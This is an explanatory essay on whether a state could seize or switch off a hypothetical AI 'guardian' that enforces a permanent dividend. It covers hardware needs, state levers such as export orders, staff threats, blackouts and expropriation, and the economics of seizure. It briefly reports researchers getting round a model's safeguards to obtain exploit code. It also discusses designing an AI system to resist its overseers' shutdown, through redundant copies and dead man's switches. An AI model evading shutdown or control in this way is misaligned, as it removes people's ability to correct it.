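# Where an AI guardian would run, and whether its host state could seize it

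## What does an AI guardian need in order to run?

An AI guardian is an AI system, not yet built, that would have the task and the means of enforcing a commitment against a government. The commitment might be a limit in a constitution or a permanent payment to every resident. Such promises usually depend on later officials, who can break them. A guardian would not retire or lose an election, and some writers on the long-term future argue that AI could preserve an institution for millions of years. But any guardian would be software running on chips in a building, usually on some state's territory. Much of its value therefore depends on whether that state could take the machines or switch them off.

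Suppose a country of 50 million people pays every resident a yearly dividend of $1,000 from a common fund, and an AI system controls the payments. The parliament that set this up wanted the dividend to be permanent, but some years later a new government wants to halve it. The dividend costs $50 billion a year, so halving it would free $25 billion a year.

The *bound state* is the one whose government the guardian must hold to the promise. The *host state* controls the territory where the guardian's hardware is located, and may or may not be the bound state. *Seizure* means a state taking physical or legal control of that hardware, by order or by force. Seizure becomes *capture* if it lets the state use the guardian, its cryptographic keys or its powers for the state's own ends. *Disablement* means stopping the guardian from working, for example by cutting its power, whether or not anyone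 gains the use of it.

### Why switching it off may be enough

The new government only has to disable the guardian for long enough to replace it, which doesn't require making the guardian work for it. If the treasury sends the dividend and the guardian only checks each round of payments and blocks any that falls short, then once the servers are off, the treasury can send half and nothing blocks it. If the guardian itself issues the payment orders, disabling it stops the whole dividend, which is more than the government wanted and would enrage a large share of 50 million people. But a ministry that has already prepared its own payment list can start sending the smaller amount almost at once.

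How easily a government could take the guardian's fund depends partly on where the money comes from. If taxes or oil royalties feed the fund every year, the government probably collects that income already and can divert it before it reaches the guardian. A large stock of assets that can be moved only with the guardian's keys is harder to take. Disabling the guardian freezes those assets, so a government that wants to spend them must either capture the guardian or get a court order telling the banks that hold them to accept a new signatory. A designer could also add a dead man's switch that tells the banks to pay out the whole fund to residents if the guardian goes silent for, say, thirty days. A government that disabled the guardian would then lose the fund, provided the banks still followed the old instruction after the government had told them not to.

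Capture is the bigger prize, then, but repeal can often do without it. Protection against capture alone leaves the dividend exposed.

### Storing a guardian and running one

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus code that does arithmetic with them. Its size on disk is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits each one takes up. One trillion parameters at 8 bits (1 byte) each take up 1 trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte.

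Real models are now about this size or somewhat larger. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model's download page, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. The actual files take up 1.56 terabytes, mainly because only the largest group of parameters uses 4 bits each and the rest use 16, according to the server-rental company Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4 bit on a single 8xB300 pod*.

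Most companies behind the leading closed models keep the models' sizes secret. Alan D. Thompson, who compiles model sizes, cites an estimate by Bojie Li of Pine AI, who inferred size from how many facts a model can recall. Li put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The estimate is very loose, but the uncertainty hardly matters for storage. The DGX B300, an AI server from the American chip company NVIDIA, comes with eight drives of 3.84 terabytes each. One drive would hold two copies of Kimi K3, and all eight would hold a model at the top of Li's range, even at 8 bits per parameter.

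A guardian's weights are easy to copy, hide, or carry across a border, but the guardian can't pay anyone while its weights are only stored on a drive.

The model must fit in the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, with room left for the text it is working on. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on any one token (a word or piece of a word), but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to stay loaded. The DGX B300 server has eight GPUs with 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a program for running models, says Kimi K3 "can barely fit" in one such server and needs at least 16 GPUs if they are the older B200 chips. The recipe in vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* runs a smaller model, with one trillion parameters compressed to 4 bits, on eight GPUs of a still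 older type.

One copy of a large model therefore takes roughly one server, and servers' power needs are growing. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* describes the successor to the B300, which has the same amount of GPU memory and works faster, but draws about two-thirds more power.

| | DGX B300 | DGX Rubin NVL8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 2.3 TB | 2.3 TB |
| Power per server | 14.5 kW | about 24 kW |
| Power for 10,000 servers, before cooling | 145 MW | about 240 MW |

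NVIDIA's planning figure for large sites is a little lower, at 100 megawatts for 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At that rate, the 80,000 GPUs in 10,000 servers would need 200 megawatts.

The dividend would probably not need 10,000 copies of the model. The transfers are ordinary database work, and the model would only judge who counts as a resident, which claims look fraudulent, and whether the government is cheating. If it spent 1,000 tokens of reasoning, or about 750 words, on every resident each month, it would need to generate 50 billion tokens a month. vLLM measured Kimi K3 at 370 tokens a second for a single user on 16 GPUs. At that speed, one installation would need more than four years, so finishing within the month would take about 52 installations, or 104 eight-GPU servers. These would draw about 1.5 megawatts if each used as much power as a B300 server. This estimate is high because real installations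 handle many requests at once.

Ten thousand copies would suit a guardian with much wider duties, such as checking all of the government's accounts for ways to avoid the dividend while defending its own network against the government's hackers. The guardian's workload therefore determines whether its hardware fits in a room or needs its own power station.

### What the servers depend on

NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for big installations, puts four B300 servers in a rack. The small guardian would fill 26 racks. Ten thousand servers would fill 2,500 racks and weigh nearly 1,700 tonnes, not counting the racks. A host state would notice a building that size and the power line it needs.

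Electricity is the first thing the building must bring in. Each B300 has twelve power supplies and can run on six, so it keeps working if up to six fail. The spare supplies don't help if the whole site loses outside power, but batteries and diesel generators can then run the site until the fuel runs out.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. NVIDIA rates the B300's maximum heat output at 49,476 BTU an hour, equal to the 14.5 kilowatts of power it draws, and specifies that the air entering the machine must be between 10 and 30 °C. NVIDIA offers the Rubin server only in a liquid-cooled version, which needs special racks with coolant pipework. If the pumps stop, the servers have to shut down even if they still have power.

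The guardian also needs two kinds of network. Fast links inside the building join the GPUs into one machine, while ordinary fibre carries the guardian's instructions to the banks and brings back news of births, deaths and changes of address. Without the fibre, the guardian cannot pay anyone, even though it can still compute.

Hardware also breaks often. The infrastructure company Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analysed a cluster of 63 servers with 504 GPUs, where the operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days and kept three servers as spares. At that rate, 10,000 servers would have about 49 failures a day. Many would be minor, since the error code for ten of the 17 called for only a restart or a reset. The cluster was also training a model, which keeps all the chips working in sync for weeks, and a guardian might put less strain on its hardware.

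*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites a more worrying figure from IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. If that is the share of servers lost each month and no one replaces them, half the fleet would be gone in between 14 months and just under three years. A host state could slowly disable the guardian by holding up deliveries of parts, without entering the building.

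An AI guardian would also need repairs. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the fault tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Software accounted for 46% of the tickets, hardware for 41%, and the building or its environment for 13%. A capable AI could probably fix most of the software faults itself. A reset would clear some of the hardware faults, but for the rest someone has to open a rack and swap a part or reseat a cable. At present, technicians do this work, and they live under the host state's law, as do the operators who would receive the state's orders.

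Robots may take over this work in time. A Microsoft research project aims for data centres that maintain themselves, and its robots already handle optical cables in tests. However, TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, from August 2026, reports that Meta had acknowledged internally that robots could not manage the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 systems. It also quotes the head of one robotics company, who described the field as "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

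Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI development, proposed a much stricter test in January 2026: whether AI systems could keep running and making more copies of themselves if every human died. Cotra judged that they clearly could not yet, but thought it more likely than not that they could within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an Asterisk interview from later that year, Cotra said such systems would have to operate mines, factories and chip plants, among other things. A guardian could get by with less because it doesn't need to copy itself. But a permanent dividend will outlast many generations of chips, and each new generation has to come from a factory that somebody else controls. Even if on-site robots replaced its repair technicians, the guardian would still depend on suppliers.

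### Accounts, registers and legal powers

Even with perfect hardware, a guardian could act only through other institutions. To make a payment, for example, it needs banks to change the balances in two accounts, which they do because law and contract require them to follow its instructions. If parliament repeals the law that put the guardian in charge of the fund, a bank that keeps following the guardian's instructions may be breaking the law.

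The guardian also needs an accurate list of the people to pay. In most countries a public office keeps the register of residents, and a hostile government could stop sharing it. The guardian's list would then gradually go out of date, so it would pay people who had died and miss newborn children. The government could also redefine "resident" to exclude half the population, which would halve the cost of the dividend. The guardian would keep paying the full rate to everyone still on the list, unless its instructions fixed the definition and it had an independent way to check the list.

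The fund can keep its assets in foreign banks, but the register and most of the residents' own accounts cannot be moved abroad, so the bound state can reach them wherever the servers are.

### At home or abroad

If the servers are in the bound state, a government that wants to halve the dividend can use the police or its authority over the power grid to disable the guardian. The technicians and police are residents who would each lose half their dividend, which might slow the government down. But this is a weak defence, because the government can offer the people it needs far more than the $500 a year they would lose.

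If the guardian runs abroad, the bound state, which saves money when the dividend shrinks, cannot lawfully send its police to seize it. The foreign host could seize it but would save nothing by cutting the dividend. However, the guardian then depends on a government that has no obligation to the 50 million residents. That government might switch the guardian off as a favour to the bound state, or capture it to gain leverage over another country's money. The bound state can also still block the foreign servers' connection where it enters the country, or forbid its own banks to act on the servers' instructions. Either would affect residents waiting for the dividend much as cutting the servers' power would.

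## What can a state do to machines on its territory?

A state rarely needs soldiers to stop a computer. It can usually write to the company that runs the machine, and if that fails it has stronger measures. From the least force to the most, they are:

| Measure | Who has to obey | How fast it works | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the operator | The company's managers | Hours | Disablement; capture if the managers agree to change the software |
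| Pressure on staff | Individual employees | Hours to days | Disablement; capture if they hold the keys |
| Cutting network or power | Telecom companies or the grid operator | Minutes for the network; for power, as long as the generators have fuel | Disablement |
| Court-ordered seizure | The police and the data centre's owner | About a day, once a judge has signed | Disablement, and a copy of anything readable on the drives |
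| Expropriation or requisition | The company's workers, under new bosses | Days | Usually capture |
| Armed occupation | Soldiers, then technicians | Hours to take the building, much longer to run it | Disablement; capture if the technicians cooperate |
| Destruction | Soldiers or a demolition crew | Minutes to hours | Disablement only |

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Its central demand, quoted by Bloomberg (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before sending either model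 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

Lutnick, as quoted, demanded a licence, not a shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off worldwide and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" but confirmed that the company was complying. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic later said the order took effect immediately.

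The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sales of sensitive technology to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick gave that risk as the reason for the order.

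The department sends such notices privately and calls them "is-informed" letters. It had used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The legal authority for it was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that three of the department's published opinions had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, and that a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress.

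The two sides explain the order differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could do the same. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that the letter had needed no review by other departments. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the 2018 act. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published their letter.

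The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

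One letter disabled a widely used AI system within an evening, without any official touching a server. When the system came back 19 days later, it behaved somewhat differently and its owner had new obligations. This falls well short of capture, but it shows how a state can bargain for some control over software by disabling it.

The method would suit a host state that wanted to stop a foreign country's guardian, since all 50 million residents in the dividend example would be foreign persons under the host's law. The host could also use it on machines abroad if the operator were a company from the host state. Removing the operator wouldn't help much, because the host could send the same letter to the building's owner.

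### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Four months before the export order, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic loosen its terms for military use of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

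At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems, and cut it off from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later noted that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential. The second was closer to capture, because it would have let the state use the system on terms the owner had refused.

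Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Some agencies blocked Claude that same day. Hegseth did not carry out the Defense Production Act threat.

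The ban on contractors matters most for a guardian. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google, which both do business with the Pentagon, so the ban as Hegseth wrote it threatened the company's access to servers. A host state could put the same pressure on whoever sells a guardian its chips and spare parts.

The case also shows how little a builder can do once a state has a working copy. The court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after handing it over for use on Pentagon systems, and cannot see what the Pentagon asks it. The two restrictions were contract terms with no technical means of enforcement. The builder's only remaining control is the model's training, which can make it refuse some requests. In 2025, for instance, the commercial version of Claude refused certain prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and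 its partners fixed the problem. But a state that had a guardian's weights in readable form could retrain the guardian to stop refusing.

### Threatening the staff

Police can also threaten an operator's employees individually. In September 2021, just before Russia's parliamentary elections, the Kremlin wanted Google and Apple to remove an app that allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had made to tell protest voters which candidates to support. The Washington Post reported the following March that agents had come to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the agents came to her room and told her the deadline still stood. Within hours, both companies had stopped offering the app in Russia. Apple's main representative in Moscow had had a similar experience.

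The agents needed only an employee in the country, because the people at headquarters who could remove the app cared what happened to her. This would have worked even if every server had been abroad. A law signed that July had required large foreign internet companies to open offices in Russia, which put more such employees within reach.

If a state threatens someone who works on a guardian, the result depends on what that person can do. A technician who can only swap parts could disable the machine by pulling cables. An administrator with the signing keys could give the state the fund. Designers can keep keys away from staff in the host state, but someone with authority over the guardian may still give in to protect a jailed colleague.

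### Cutting the network and the power

On 29 September 2025 the Taliban government cut off internet access across Afghanistan. Mobile phone service went down too, since it relied on the same fibre. NetBlocks, a group that monitors connectivity, measured traffic at about 1% of normal. The blackout lasted around two days and disrupted flights and banking. Taliban officials had shut off fibre in several provinces earlier that month, saying they wanted to prevent immorality. During the national blackout, however, they denied any ban and blamed worn-out cables.

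A government that only wanted to halve a dividend would probably do something narrower, such as ordering telecom companies to block traffic to the guardian's known addresses. This would hurt fewer people, and the state could pass it off as a fault for a while. But the state would gain no control over the guardian, and a long block would trigger the fund's dead man's switch, if it has one.

Cutting the power takes longer. In January 2022 Kazakhstan, then one of the world's largest hosts of Bitcoin mining, was short of electricity, and its national grid operator cut off the miners from the 24th. Their warehouses full of specialised computers were similar to data centres. If a data centre has backup generators, a state that controls the roads can block fuel deliveries.

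### Taking the machines, or destroying them

Unless a treaty protects the premises, a judge in the host state can authorise police to search a data centre and remove or copy what they find. The judge usually decides without hearing the owner, who may first learn of the warrant when officers arrive. In January 2012, American prosecutors shut down the file-sharing service Megaupload, which they accused of mass copyright infringement. The service rented more than a thousand servers from a company in Virginia. Federal agents copied selected data from the servers and left the machines in place. Prosecutors had also frozen Megaupload's money, so it could no longer pay the hosting bill. If police copied a guardian's drives, they might obtain its weights and keys, which would bring the state closer to capturing it.

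Expropriation means taking ownership of a business, while requisition means taking the use of it for a time. Both can leave the machines running and change who gives the orders. On 16 July 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that put the Russian subsidiary of the French food company Danone, and the Danish brewer Carlsberg's stake in the Russian brewer Baltika, under the "temporary management" of a state agency. New directors took over, and the workers kept making yoghurt and beer. Carlsberg still legally owned its shares. That October it cancelled Baltika's licences to brew its international brands, but it couldn't get the breweries back. If a state took over a guardian's operator in this way, it would also get the administrators, their passwords and the maintenance contracts, so taking over the operator is the most direct route to capturing the guardian.

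Soldiers can seize a building faster than they can learn to run it. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine on 4 March 2022, after a night of fighting. They were an invading army, but they had the same physical control that a host state has. They needed the Ukrainian operators and kept them at work under guard. That September the last of the six reactors stopped supplying the grid. A data centre is simpler to run than a nuclear plant. Soldiers who occupied one might be unable to use a well-encrypted guardian even if every technician cooperated, but the occupation would still disable it.

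Destroying machines requires no cooperation from anyone inside the site, as the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed. A state may also get the owner to destroy them. In July 2013 the British government threatened legal action against the newspaper *The Guardian* over secret files it had received from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence. Staff destroyed the computers in the basement with angle grinders and drills while two government technicians watched. The newspaper had copies of the files in other countries and went on publishing from them. Destroying one site would likewise stop an AI guardian only if nothing elsewhere could take over.

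### What a court can undo

In many countries the law forbids some of this. The best-known American case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. The United States was fighting in Korea, and its steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared a stoppage would endanger the troops, and on 8 April he ordered the Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer seized them on paper, by telling the steel companies' presidents to keep running them as managers for the United States.

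On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that a president's power to take property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act that Hegseth raised in 2026, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it hadn't met them. (Congress later let that act's requisition power lapse.) In a concurring opinion that lawyers now cite more often than Black's, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president goes against what Congress has decided. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group, because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes.

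Truman obeyed the ruling and gave the mills back at once, but the government had already held them for 55 days. If a government held a guardian for that long and a dividend came due in that time, it could pay out only half, and residents would have to sue for the rest.

The ruling also restrains only a president who acts without Congress. If the parliament in the dividend example passed a law abolishing the guardian, *Youngstown* would give a court no grounds to block it. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, but even at $500,000 a server, the small guardian's 104 servers would cost $52 million, or about 0.2% of what the government would save each year by halving the dividend. A constitution that protects the dividend itself would be a stronger barrier, as long as the government can't amend it.

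Judges are also reluctant to overrule a government on national security, and the Pentagon dispute has divided them. In August 2026 the California court held that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism, and that the ban on contractors went beyond anything Congress had authorised. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different statute. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military work. The same court had declined in the spring to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference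 with military supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

Court cases can also be too slow to matter. An Anthropic customer sued over the June export order on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and Lutnick had withdrawn the order a week later.

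All of these limits depend on the government obeying the courts. The Supreme Court would have had no means of removing Sawyer from the steel mills if Truman had refused to give them up. In May 1861, early in the American Civil War, the army was holding John Merryman, a Maryland man, at Fort McHenry without trial. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the fort's commander to bring Merryman to court. The commander refused, and when Taney sent a marshal to enforce the order, soldiers would not let him through the gate. Taney wrote an opinion that President Abraham Lincoln had no power to authorise such detentions, but admitted that he had met "a force too strong for me to overcome". He had a copy sent to Lincoln, who continued the detentions.

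## When would a host state seize the guardian?

Foreign companies own mines, factories and phone networks in almost every country, and the host state's police could occupy any of them tomorrow. Economists and political scientists have studied for half a century why host states usually leave these assets alone and why they sometimes seize them. Their findings apply fairly well to a guardian, with one large exception. A state that seizes a mine gains little unless the mine keeps producing, but a government that wants to halve the dividend gains as soon as the guardian stops.

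### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who coordinated a large Harvard study of multinational companies, described the host's advantage in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company builds anything, it can go elsewhere, so a government that wants its money and skills offers generous terms. Once the company has dug a mine, it can't take the mine away, and the government can raise taxes, demand a share or take the whole business. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, and later summarized the host's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden, *The realist adjusts the sails*, 2000). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how the company's position then gets worse, as local firms learn to do the work and large profits sent abroad make the original terms look like a bad deal.

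A guardian's designers would also have the most bargaining power before they chose a site. Several governments might compete for the investment, and each would promise to leave the machines alone. Once the designers had paid for the building and its power line, they could leave only by paying for new ones elsewhere.

Vernon's argument fits mines and oil wells better than factories. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and did not find that their bargains generally decayed in this way. A manufacturer can keep offering the host new technology, which the host loses if it seizes the plant. A guardian resembles both a mine and a factory, because its building can't move but its chips need replacing every few years. Foreign chip suppliers would therefore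 have some leverage over a host that wanted to keep the guardian running, but none over a host that wanted to shut it down.

Allies can help too, though perhaps not in time to prevent a seizure. The American company Kennecott had built up support inside and outside Chile before the country nationalised its copper mines in 1971, and it got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no such allies in Chile and got nothing. But both companies lost their mines, and compensating a guardian's owner would not restore anyone's dividend.

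### A promise that lasts while it pays

Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (working paper 1990, final version 1994) models the problem. Each year a foreign company decides how much to invest, and then the host decides whether to honour their agreement or keep everything the project has produced. No court can enforce the agreement. If the host cheats, the company never invests there again, and the host can't run the project without the company.

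For a host that doesn't mind risk, the promise holds as long as

t + aV ≥ r

where r is this year's whole output, t is the part the agreement gives the host, and V is the value, counted from next year, of everything the host will receive later if it behaves. The number a, between 0 and 1, is how much the host values a dollar next year compared with a dollar now.

In one of their examples, the company invests 1 every year. The project produces 4 in half of all years and nothing in the others, so the average profit is 1 a year. If the host gets all of that profit, it receives 2 in each good year. It can then accept its 2 and expect an average of 1 a year from then on, or seize all 4 and never get anything again. Honouring the agreement is better only if the later income is worth at least 2 today, which requires a to be at least two-thirds. If the host is more impatient, the company has to invest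 less so that there is less to seize.

The company does best by starting small and paying the host late. As the promised payments come closer, the host has more to lose by cheating, so the company can safely invest more. A guardian's designers could copy this by adding servers gradually and paying rent every year instead of one large fee at the start. They should also avoid an end date. Thomas and Worrall point out that the host would certainly take everything in a final year, so an investor who foresaw this would never begin. Some hosts act earlier, as Egypt did when it took over the Suez Canal Company 12 years before its concession ran out.

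### When states have taken foreign property

Seizures have come in waves. Kobrin counted at least 1,535 firms forced to give up their property in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. *Crisis and contract breach* (Jensen, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) uses a different count, of 439 expropriations in 80 developing countries from 1971 to 2006. Of these, 375 happened before 1980, 16 in the 1980s, and 48 after that.

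In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin found that from 1960 to 2006 governments nationalised oil companies more often when oil was expensive and when political institutions were weak. In an earlier summary for VoxEU, they counted 73 such nationalisations up to 2002. The pattern also held within individual countries, so weak institutions in oil-rich countries can't alone explain it. A guardian would likewise become more tempting to seize as its fund grew.

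Outside pressure, by contrast, seems to make seizure less likely. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a financial crisis cuts expropriations in the following year by 54%, and that an agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cuts them by 39%. They argue that governments short of money have the most reason to avoid frightening lenders. But in a survey of investors by the World Bank's political risk insurer, 66% said a financial crisis raises the risk of expropriation and 10% said it lowers it. Jensen and colleagues' estimates compare each country with itself at other times, which removes many differences between countries, but only 21 of the seizures in their data happened in a year when a crisis began.

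This finding may not carry over to the dividend. Jensen and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Rachel Wellhausen suggesting that bondholders may even welcome an expropriation if they think it will bring the government revenue. Lenders to an indebted state could also welcome a $25 billion cut in its spending.

Punishment can also backfire. In 1962 the US Congress required the president to cut aid to any country that seized American property without compensation. The United States used the law only once, against Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), which had taken over some American companies' petrol distribution. Thomas and Worrall report that Ceylon then nationalised nearly all the rest, because it had already lost the aid and had nothing more to lose.

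Expropriations were rare in the 1980s, which convinced some researchers that the practice was dying out. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, thought it unlikely to return soon, but the number of expropriations began to rise again around that time. Lünsche (2026), in *What resource nationalism means for Africa's miners*, describes several African governments seizing mining assets and others rewriting mining laws or demanding larger stakes. Rich democracies also expropriate companies. Britain nationalised the Chinese-owned British Steel in July 2026, according to Cassels (2026), in *UK nationalizes British Steel, Jingye challenges legality of takeover*.

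Checks on a government may affect how it tries to take control of property more than whether it tries. Esberg and Perlman's *Covert Confiscation* studied expropriations in developing countries from 1960 to 2014 and found that constrained governments tend to avoid the most direct methods. A host state with a parliament and strong courts might therefore leave the guardian's building alone and use licences, taxes or fuel deliveries to put pressure on it.

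### A test for seizure

These findings fit a simple rule. A government gains from seizing the guardian, on average, if

p × B > C

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, B is the gain to those in power if it does, and C is the expected cost, which they pay whether or not it succeeds. "Seizure" here includes disablement. B has to be the gain to those in power because they make the decision, and the country may gain nothing. Johnston, Janz and Mahdavi (2015) argue that taking foreign property does not typically benefit the public.

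Suppose halving the dividend frees 100 units of money a year. (In the earlier example it freed $25 billion, so one unit would be $250 million.) The guardian also does other work for the state, such as catching tax fraud, worth 30 a year, and its operators would withdraw this after any attempt. Other countries would retaliate with trade restrictions that cost 500 once. The government discounts the future at 5% a year, so 100 a year for ever is worth 100 ÷ 0.05 today. Then

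B = 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000

C = 30 ÷ 0.05 + 500 = 1,100

and seizure pays if p is greater than 1,100 ÷ 2,000, or 0.55.

A safeguard can lower p, lower B or raise C. For example, hiding the guardian or keeping a working copy elsewhere lowers p. The table shows how the threshold changes with B or C.

| Change from the starting case | B | C | Seizure pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,100 | 0.55 |
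| Half the money is out of the government's reach | 1,000 | 1,100 | Never |
| The guardian's other services are worth 60 a year | 2,000 | 1,700 | 0.85 |
| Retaliation costs 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 0.80 |
| The government discounts at 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |
| The government counts only its next four years, and retaliation comes later | 355 | 106 | 0.30 |

Impatience holds the government back in the dividend example, as the 10% row shows, because the government suffers the retaliation immediately but saves only a little each year. In Thomas and Worrall's model, impatience made the host more dangerous because the host takes its gain at once and bears the losses later. If the prize were instead a fund of 2,000 that the government could spend straight away, discounting at 10% would cut the threshold to 0.40.

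The last row is more worrying because a government often leaves office before it has to pay compensation. *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026) reports that British Steel's former owner was still demanding compensation in late August. Such disputes can last for years, so a later government may have to settle them.

For a guardian on the bound state's own territory, p is the hardest number to change, and it is close to 1 if nothing defends the machines. C would then have to exceed 2,000, which means raising the cost of retaliation from 500 to 1,400, or $350 billion in the dividend example. Few foreign governments would start a dispute on that scale to protect other people's dividends.

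Moving the guardian abroad does not remove the incentive either, even if the host's own B is close to zero, because the bound state could pay the host to switch the guardian off. If doing so would cost the host 1,100 and save the bound state 2,000, a payment of 1,500 would leave both governments better off. The bound state would decline to offer it only if it expected enough retaliation against itself to outweigh the gain, or if it couldn't trust the host to keep the machines off after taking the money.

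### Small risks over two centuries

Even a well-protected guardian would face some risk every year, and a permanent dividend has to survive every one of those years. If the risk is r each year, the chance of lasting n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk of seizure | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% |

For a 90% chance of lasting 200 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.05%. A yearly risk of 0.1% would leave about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years.

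Past seizures give a rough idea of the risk. The firms in Kobrin's count held 4.4% of all foreign-owned business assets, by book value, in the countries that seized them. Spread over 17 years, that is about 0.26% a year, though the true rate was probably higher because there was less foreign investment in the early years. At 0.26% a year, a guardian would have about a 59% chance of going 200 years without being seized. Its risk could be higher, because few of those firms kept a government from getting $25 billion a year.

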